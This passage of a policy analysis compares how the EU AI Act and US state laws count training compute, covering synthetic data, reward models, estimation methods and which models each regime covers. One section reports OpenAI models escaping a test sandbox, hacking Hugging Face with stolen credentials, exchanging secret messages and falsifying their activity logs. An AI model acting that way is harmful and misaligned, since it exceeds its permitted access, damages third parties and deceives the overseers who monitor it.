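The EU counts the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, including those for samples the developer threw away. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10.

By contrast, the guidelines exclude experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". Under a literal reading, a developer that keeps 1 sample in 100 must count the compute used to generate the whole batch, while one that keeps no samples counts none of it. The distinction makes sense because a fully discarded batch never reaches the model, but it gives developers some room to describe a poor batch as a failed experiment.

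The exclusion for public data is practical, because a developer that collects text from the web often can't tell which parts a model wrote, let alone how much compute they took. However, the guidelines set no condition on who published the data or why. A provider could generate a dataset, post it online and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. Doing so would share the data with competitors, which may deter providers if the data is valuable.

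The Commission's rule doesn't depend on who generated the data, so a provider that buys private synthetic data from another company's model should count the compute behind it. But the provider usually can't calculate that amount. Microsoft, for instance, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4, and OpenAI hasn't published the parameter count needed for an exact figure. The provider also can't consult hardware records, because the chips belong to someone else.

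A company might train its next model on answers that its current model gave to customers. The EU doesn't count the compute used to generate those answers towards the current model's total. It is less clear whether that compute counts towards the next model's total, because the company generated the answers to serve customers but later used them as private synthetic data. The wording of the rule appears to include it.

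### Failed runs and experiments

None of the laws specifies whether work lost to hardware failures, which are common in large training runs, counts toward the total. The lost work hardly affects the total, because developers save copies of a model at intervals and repeat only the work done since the latest copy. Failures about every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced chip utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues.

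If a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations on a training run, abandons it because of a flaw and starts again from scratch, the first run contributes only knowledge. The Commission's guidelines exclude compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", which seems to cover this case. If the developer instead starts the second run from a saved copy of the first, the compute used to produce that copy counts because it shaped the final parameters.

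The same exclusion covers research into more efficient training methods, which may take many smaller runs. California's law doesn't mention research, but it would be hard to argue that a model "was trained using" the compute from an experiment on a different model.

These exclusions are reasonable for a measure of a single model, but they make training compute a poor measure of the resources a company used to develop the model. Two models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each would have the same legal total, even if one company copied a published method and the other first used 10^26 operations on experiments.

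### Reward models and repeated calculations

A reward model is a separate model that scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models and other auxiliary models, but don't mention the compute used to run them. The general rule probably includes that compute, since the scores directly affect what the main model learns. It is unclear whether the American laws count the compute used to train a reward model, because that training may not be computing "for" reinforcement learning.

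Epoch AI considers the omission of reward models serious. It points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic reached gold-medal level. OpenAI's researchers credited their result partly to a "universal verifier" and reward models. The EU would not count the compute used to train them.

The EU also excludes the operations used to recalculate activations, which can make a difference to the total. Activations are intermediate results that a network produces during the forward pass and needs for the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers sometimes delete them and calculate them again. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the operations for each token from about 6 per parameter to about 8. The American laws have no such exclusion, and the chips do perform these operations during training, so on a literal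 reading they count. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula would then have about 1.07 × 10^26. Developers can often avoid repeating everything, so this is close to the largest possible effect, and a court might well prefer the standard formula.

### The EU's methods and margin of error

The guidelines accept both of the standard ways to estimate compute. With the hardware-based method, which starts from the chips' speed and running time, a provider whose number of chips changes during training makes a separate calculation for each period and adds up the results. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, this gives

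370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

For a large dense language model, the architecture-based method uses the standard formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This covers only the tokens the model trains on, so the provider must separately add the compute used to generate synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts, at about 2 × N per token.

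The simple formula is usually good enough. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and partly on texts of 131,000. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

Counting compute from hardware records covers everything that ran on the chips but doesn't separate two processes sharing a chip, so a provider that trains its reward model alongside the main model may be unable to subtract the compute that the EU excludes. The architecture-based method can separate the stages, but a regulator can check the result only by learning details that companies keep secret.

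The Article 51 presumption depends on the actual amount of compute, so the 30 per cent margin of error in the guidelines doesn't raise the threshold. But a provider can make an honest and acceptable estimate below 10^25 for a model whose actual compute is above it.

The choice of method can have the same effect. Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. With a difference of that size, a model could have a hardware-based estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 and an architecture-based estimate of 8.6 × 10^24, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The guidelines require only one estimate, but a provider that calculated both and reported the lower would have to believe it was accurate and document its assumptions. The Commission can demand those records, so this is a risky way to avoid the duties.

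The American state laws prescribe no method for estimating compute and allow no margin of error. A developer whose estimate is 9.5 × 10^25 has to decide for itself how sure it is that the real figure is below 10^26.

### Integers and low-precision training

The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the state laws count "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers, while floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point and can represent very large or very small values. Chips can work with either kind in various sizes, measured in bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second.

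Developers commonly train in 16-bit floating point and have begun to use 8-bit formats. The European Commission requires providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". Moving from 16 to 8 bits therefore doesn't change a model's total, even though it may halve training time and cost.

Counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, is sensible because precision has little effect on what the model learns. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32 bits performs only slightly better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. If regulators counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, a developer could switch from 16 bits to 8 and halve its legal total while producing almost the same model.

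Precision can still cause errors in the hardware-based method, because the calculation must use the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. For 5,000 H100 chips running for 50 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the 16-bit peak speed gives about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer actually trained in 8 bits at the same utilisation, the correct figure is about 1.7 × 10^25, so using the 16-bit speed would wrongly place the model below the EU threshold.

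The laws themselves differ on training with integers. The American laws would count every operation. In the EU, a provider could argue that integer operations fall outside the wording of Article 51(2), and the guidelines' rule on precision refers only to floating-point numbers. Excluding integer operations would defeat the purpose of the threshold, and the Commission could still designate the model. Developers of large models mostly use floating-point formats, so the difference has mattered little in practice.

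It could become important if developers adopt designs such as BitNet, a network whose parameters take up about one bit each. BitNet replaces most multiplications with additions, which cut the energy needed by a factor of 8.8 to 38.8 in one comparison. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the standard formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a network. However, they derived this figure from the energy used per operation, while the laws count operations. Replacing a multiplication and an addition with one addition only roughly halves the count. Their more general advice to count the operations actually performed is a better guide.

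New York's original RAISE Act had the most open wording. According to the New York State Senate, it referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. When legislators replaced the text, they adopted California's phrase, which names only those two kinds of operation.

### How the count can decide a model's status

Two hypothetical models show when these differences matter. Both have the same proportions of pre-training, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, but one is ten times the size of the other.

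| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Total without synthetic data | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Total with synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The larger model is above the EU threshold whether or not the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. In California it is a frontier model only if that compute counts. If it doesn't, the developer need not publish a transparency report for the model, and a company with no other large model would have no duties as a frontier developer. California's law could also be read to count only the compute for the synthetic samples that the developer used. If the developer kept a tenth of the samples it generated, the total would be 9.15 × 10^25, still below California's threshold.

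The smaller model is below the American threshold on any reading. In the EU, the compute used to generate its synthetic data takes the total past 10^25, so its provider must notify the Commission. If the provider publishes the dataset, the total falls to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, although the model has not changed. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, generating this data would cost roughly $1 million. Some companies might give away a dataset that cost this much to avoid the EU's duties, though the Commission could still designate the model.

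Counting synthetic data changes whether a law covers a model only if the model is fairly close to the threshold. In these examples, synthetic data adds a sixth to the rest of the total, so it matters only for models with between 8.6 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations on the narrow count, or the equivalent range in the EU. The range widens as developers use more synthetic data. If generating the data took as much compute as all the training, every model between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 on the narrow count would be covered or not depending on how California's law is read.

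### The framework in the Joint Research Centre study

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They intended this definition to survive changes in training methods, which would soon make a list of techniques out of date.

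AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, is a test case for the definition. Before each move, the program searched through many possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute.

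The search didn't update any parameters, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, because the program generated its games with the network it was training, and those games would have been much less useful for training a different one. The search therefore counts. The same reasoning applies to a language model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

The second case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one stage of post-training, the institute collected answers from several models and used GPT-4o to score them. The framework excludes these answers and scores because other developers could reuse them. The institute also calculated how likely its own model was to give each answer, and this counts because the results are useful only for that model. That calculation and the training itself took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared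 with 4 × 10^25 for the whole model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2, which shows how little compute an improvement can take. The choice of rule makes no practical difference to the total in this case.

The Commission departed from the framework on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, even if it is unpublished. Under their approach, both invented models above would stay below their thresholds. They argue that a company that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher total than one that buys the same data, and that auditors can't reliably detect synthetic text. But they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

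The Commission's choice fits the Act better. It also prevents developers from shifting more and more of the work into data generation, where it would not count toward the total. However, it requires providers to estimate something that outsiders can hardly verify.

Erben and colleagues would also require providers to calculate compute by both methods and take the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product. For the estimates above of 1.2 × 10^25 and 8.6 × 10^24, this gives about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The rule would stop providers from choosing the more convenient method, and a large gap between the figures would alert the regulator to a possible error.

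Their final rule would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. They reason that thresholds are ten times apart, so an error of this size seldom matters. That is true for most models, but a provider just below a threshold would have an obvious reason to use it. The Commission's guidelines don't include this exemption.

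### Epoch AI's critique

In their 2025 article, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers criticise adding pre-training compute to post-training compute and comparing the sum with a threshold. One objection is that an operation in one stage may improve the model far more than an operation in another, and the sum hides this difference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, improved its score on a hard mathematics competition from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

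Epoch AI also objects that the sum leaves out much of the work that makes a model capable, including reward models and the training of teacher models for distillation. Even a rule that covers synthetic data may be too narrow. The developer of Kimi K2 used other models to create practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also use models to judge and filter text that people wrote. The Commission's general rule could cover such work because it contributes to capabilities, but the guidelines don't mention it.

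The third objection is that a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and tools, so the model can do more without further training. No rule for counting training compute can capture this improvement.

Regulators have a reasonable answer to the first objection. They could in theory give more weight to operations that improve a model more, but nobody knows what the weights should be. Erben and colleagues similarly conclude that even if researchers could measure how much an auxiliary model had improved the final model, they couldn't convert that improvement into an amount of compute. An unweighted sum is crude, but a company can calculate it, and others can at least partly check it.

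Regulators can also reply that the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argue, so it needn't rank the models above it correctly. Epoch AI largely accepts this and proposes combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing. It also suggests regulating particular applications, or companies as a whole, so that the exact definition of training matters less.

The first-filter argument works better for the EU, which counts more of the activities that Epoch AI lists and can designate models below its threshold. In the American states, the duties don't apply at all to a capable model that the count misses. The counting rule could matter for the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic places below 10^26 operations. The clarification of this figure that backslashN relays doesn't mention synthetic data, so a broader count might put some of these models above 10^26. Others would probably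 stay below it, since Anthropic also stated that many of them used considerably less.

California could settle the open questions by amending its definition. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the definition each year, and it accepted comments for its first report until 1 June 2026. The law directs the department to aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would make the definition more complicated, harder to apply before training and harder to verify, especially if the developer had bought the data. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards, but it does not have to follow the EU's method.

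For now, outsiders mostly see the narrower total. Epoch AI's public estimates include the compute used for pre-training and post-training, but not for generating synthetic data. For a model trained on a large amount of private synthetic data, these estimates will be lower than the figure its provider must calculate under the EU rules.

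## Which models are covered by one regime and not the other

In most cases, how much compute a model's training took and whether its developer released it in the EU determine which regimes cover it. These two factors divide models into four groups.

| Group | Training compute | Released in the EU? | Safety duties under | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over both thresholds | More than 10^26 | Yes | EU law and the state laws | Grok-3, perhaps Claude Opus 4 |
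| Between the thresholds | More than 10^25, up to 10^26 | Yes | EU law only | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 |
| Under both | 10^25 or less | Yes or no | Neither, unless the EU covers the model because of its capabilities | Qwen-2.5 72B, Llama 3 70B |
| United States only | More than 10^26 | No | The state laws only | Large models that a company keeps for its own use |

A model whose training compute falls between the two thresholds is covered by neither regime if it never reaches the EU market. Llama 4 Behemoth was in this position in mid-2025, when Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Meta was still training it.

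*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American and international frameworks were converging on how to govern advanced AI but diverging on what to govern, including what size of model.

### Epoch AI's counts

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it believes took less but can't confidently rule out. The list is current to about mid-2025.

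To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough chips, such as Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance. It then searched public leaderboards for any other model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold. It found language and video models at this scale, but none for still images, audio, biology or game-playing.

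Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models. Only two are above 10^26, and the other 23 run from 1.0 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25. By these estimates, roughly ten times as many models fell between the thresholds as above both in mid-2025. The eight models without a numerical estimate include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of the eight could be above 10^26.

The table gives a selection, with Epoch AI's own rating of its confidence.

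| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI, US | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, US | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, US | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Parameters and training data |
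| GPT-4o | OpenAI, US | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low | Benchmark scores |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 | High | Parameters and training data |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, US | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Hardware and training time |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Earlier model, hardware and benchmark scores |
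| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | High | Parameters and training data |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low | Training cost and chip rental prices |

The Chinese models are between the thresholds by compute, but one that ByteDance offered only in China would have no EU duties.

Nearly every model on a mid-2025 list also has until August 2027 to comply, because the EU set a later deadline for older models. The duties therefore apply first to newer models, whose training compute is less well known.

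### Disclosures and outside estimates

Few of these figures come directly from developers. Inflection, an American start-up, reported training compute of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and Meta published its total for Llama 3.1 405B. In other cases the developer released the number of parameters and training tokens, which are enough to calculate the compute. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision.

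Where the developer revealed less, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it used models with known compute to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then found the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median.

Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with most errors between 1.1 and 5. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took 6.3 × 10^24. Both models are below the EU threshold, but the estimates put them above it.

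With an error of average size, GPT-4.5's true figure could also be 1.4 × 10^26 rather than the estimated 6.4 × 10^25, which would make it a frontier model in California. Epoch AI itself groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model when it explains its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which is hard to reconcile with a figure for GPT-4.5 that is one-seventh of Grok-3's.

Classifying a model near a threshold can depend heavily on judgement, as Inflection-2.5 shows. Inflection AI said the model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's training compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much compute as that model and listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so the model doesn't clearly qualify under either figure.

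Statements about cost narrow the range of compute estimates only a little. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that spans almost the entire gap between the EU and US thresholds. The estimate is enough to place the model in the group covered only by the EU threshold, but it provides little other information about the model.

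### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

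The statement gives an upper limit for most models, but doesn't name them, give a total for any one model or explain how Anthropic counted. The figure includes reinforcement learning, but may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train any larger teacher model. Because the limit applies only to "most" models, some could be above 10^26, and these may be the largest and most capable.

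In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and perhaps Opus 5.5, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how the disclosure changed one detailed estimate.

Nesov had previously estimated that the first training of the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers, on roughly 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov considered a total four times smaller, about 7.5 × 10^25, with training in 16-bit numbers. An H100 processes 16-bit numbers at half the speed, so the number of chips would fall only by half, to 25,000. At the lower total, the model would exceed the EU threshold but not the US one, instead of exceeding both.

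Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 may also be too high. The published figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is in the upper part of its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The statement doesn't cover Opus 4 because it came out in 2025, but if later and better models took less than 10^26, there is less reason to assume that Opus 4 took more. Without Opus 4, Grok-3 would be the only model on the mid-2025 list with a numerical estimate above 10^26.

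David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump appointed to advise on AI, has said that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of that. Sacks could still be right about the remaining Claude models or the largest training runs at other companies, but 10^27 is too high an estimate of the compute needed to reach the frontier.

Anthropic had some reason to prefer a low figure, since developers have fewer duties in California for models below 10^26 FLOPs. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for lowering the threshold to 10^25, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have understated its compute to avoid regulation.

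McCandlish's expectation that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more Claude models implies that some of them were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure therefore moves several of the year's strongest models into the group that only the EU covers.

The move has less effect in California than it appears to. A single model above 10^26 makes Anthropic a large frontier developer, which must have a safety framework regardless of the size of its other models. But the framework has to cover only risks from frontier models, and Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold. The state would learn about such a model only if Anthropic chose to disclose it.

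### Models used only inside the company

Coverage can also differ in the other direction. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI had published a similar chart on 22 November that also included an unreleased model.

Neither company disclosed the training compute for these models. If training any of them took more than 10^26 operations, California's law applied from the start of training, including the duty to report to the state on the risks of internal use.

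The EU's rules are less clear on internal use. They cover it only in certain cases, such as processes essential to providing a service to others. They may cover an AI developer's use of its own model, depending on the work the model does.

A model that a company uses only for AI research is probably outside the EU's rules. If the model also writes most of the software behind the company's chatbot, the Commission could argue that it is essential for a service offered to Europeans. The company could reply that its engineers or an older model could write the software, but that becomes less convincing as the company gives the newer model more of the work.

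A third use of an internal model is to generate training data for a smaller model that the company releases. The smaller model's EU total would include the compute used to generate that data, but not the compute used to train the internal model. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it private, and release a smaller model whose EU total is below 10^25. The internal model would fall under California's law. In the EU, the presumption might not apply to the smaller model, though that model could still meet the capability test.

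An unreleased model that the company intends to sell in Europe is easier to classify, because the duty to notify the Commission can apply before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new version of a model already on the EU market would come under the existing duties even before its release. It remains unclear whether the duties cover a model from a fresh pre-training run with no planned release.

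This difference in coverage matters more as the delay between training and release grows, or if a company keeps its best model for its own research. The EU regulator might then have no clear right to information about the most capable model in existence, while a California state office received a summary of the model's risks every three months.

### How a model can change groups

In the American states, a developer with low revenue can be exempt from most duties even if its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. For example, a start-up with $200 million in revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and release it in California and the EU. It would face the full EU duties immediately, but the full California duties only once its revenue exceeded the state's threshold.

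High revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties as one if none of its models was trained with more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU can cover a model below its compute threshold because of the model's capabilities. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because they are small. Such models perform well for their compute and can attract many business customers, and the number of business customers is one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model. If the Commission designated one of these models, the EU regime would cover it and the US regime would not.

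A provider can also move a model out of the EU's upper tier by rebutting the presumption that placed it there. A new model no better than GPT-4 would be a reasonable candidate.

Video models may be covered by the EU regime but not by California's. Epoch AI's list includes OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, all without numerical estimates. The EU's 10^25 presumption can apply to them, since text-to-video models can count as general-purpose. California's definition requires a foundation model designed for "generality of output", so a developer could argue that a model which produces only video doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took.

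### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, but the reporting duty in California's SB 53 did not apply. The case became the best-known example of a gap in the law, but accounts differ on whether the compute threshold was part of the reason the duty did not apply.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.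 KQED reports this in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days after Hugging Face had shut it down. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

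METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. It found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was referring to the seriousness of the incident. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The attack caused none of these.

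The fourth kind is a closer fit. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply if the agents falsified their logs to mislead OpenAI.

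OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. State officials evidently didn't think the incident met the definition. But the question is more open than Snow's brief answer suggests.

According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. This would be true if the models involved were trained with less than 10^26 operations, because the reporting duty concerns frontier models. But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training-compute figures, which large labs generally keep secret.

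Senator Wiener, however, told Mission Local that the incident would have come under SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024. That bill had the same compute threshold, so he must have assumed that at least one of the models exceeded it.

On the public evidence, the definition of an incident, as state officials read it, was enough to exclude the attack. The models may also have been below the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold alone would therefore not have made the attack reportable, and broadening the definition alone would have done so only if one of the models was above 10^26 operations.

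*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's summary of California's November 2026 report on AI safety, lists expanded incident reporting among the recommendations, after what it describes as dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments. It also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies but doesn't mention the compute threshold. OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

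EU law would probably have required a report. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market and posed systemic risk, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property but doesn't mention cyberattacks. But the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires signatories to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

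EU coverage of the unreleased model is less certain, for the same reasons as for other internal models. But as long as GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the duty to report would not have depended on the unreleased model. A bigger weakness was that the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, after the attack, so OpenAI could have missed the reporting deadline in July without an immediate risk of a fine.

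### How many models may be covered by 2028

The number of models in each group will grow as developers spend more on computing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals at the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

These are cumulative totals of released models. The difference between the medians puts roughly 84 models between the thresholds, or about half of all models above 10^25. In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 and 2 were above 10^26, so over nine-tenths were between the thresholds. The forecast implies that more models will fall between the thresholds, but that they will make up a smaller share of all models above 10^25.

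Kumar and Manning started with the total compute available for AI. Historical training data suggested that it grew 6.3-fold a year, while a more detailed outside analysis suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research and serving users.

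Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, the total was about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, of which the largest model, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. About 90 per cent of the total went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning found a similar pattern in each year from 2017 and assumed that it would continue.

As a hypothetical example of the count, if developers used 10^28 FLOP in a year and the largest run took a fifth of it, that run would use 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of the largest would together use about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 4 models of the largest size or 45 of the smallest. All of them would exceed 10^26 FLOP.

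The result depends heavily on the largest run's share of total compute. If one company uses half the compute for a single model, few others can train anything near that size. Kumar and Manning considered past shares from 5 to 50 per cent and expected more companies to join the frontier. This uncertainty is one reason the ranges are wide.

Forecasting how many models will exceed a threshold is also different from forecasting how many will have legal duties. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will be available only in countries such as China, and that companies may hold back models to avoid the rules. But companies that modify an existing model may take on duties of their own, which would raise the number of models with duties. Their data cover only notable models, such as those with high training costs or many users, so they probably miss some models well below the frontier.

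Epoch AI has made a similar projection for 10^26 alone. The first model above that level in its data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures are extrapolated from a trend, so the 30 should not be read as a count of models released by December 2026.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they did before 2024. If a company can reach the frontier with less than 10^26, it may use its additional chips to run experiments, serve customers or train more medium-sized models. The disclosure doesn't much affect the forecasts' historical data, which end in 2023.

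Anthropic says it is unusually efficient, so other developers may need more compute for the same result. A company with better algorithms can still train larger models, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That is lower than Nesov's guess before the disclosure, which was 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit numbers, but still far above both thresholds.

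Overestimates of training compute affect the forecast for 10^25 less than the one for 10^26. A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, when outsiders had expected 2 × 10^26, drops out of the American count but stays in the European one. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as much as Anthropic's, the total above 10^25 may change little, but more of those models will have safety duties only in the EU.

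## Dividing training among runs, models or companies

The EU and California both add up the compute that goes into a model, so a developer can't lower the total by training in stages or spreading a run over several data centres. The law is less clear when a second company does part of the training. When a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, the EU's guidelines leave out the compute used to train the large model, and California's law probably does too.

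| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Unsettled points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trains in stages | The stages add up | The stages add up | Merged models in California |
| One run uses several data centres | All of it counts | All of it counts | In California, who is responsible if companies pool their chips |
| A second company modifies a model | It becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | The modified model's total includes the earlier training | EU: whether repeated changes add up. California: whether the second company is a frontier developer |
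| A new model learns from a larger one | The larger model's training doesn't count | The law doesn't mention it | EU: whether the two are legally separate models. California: whether any of the larger model's compute counts |

### One developer training in stages

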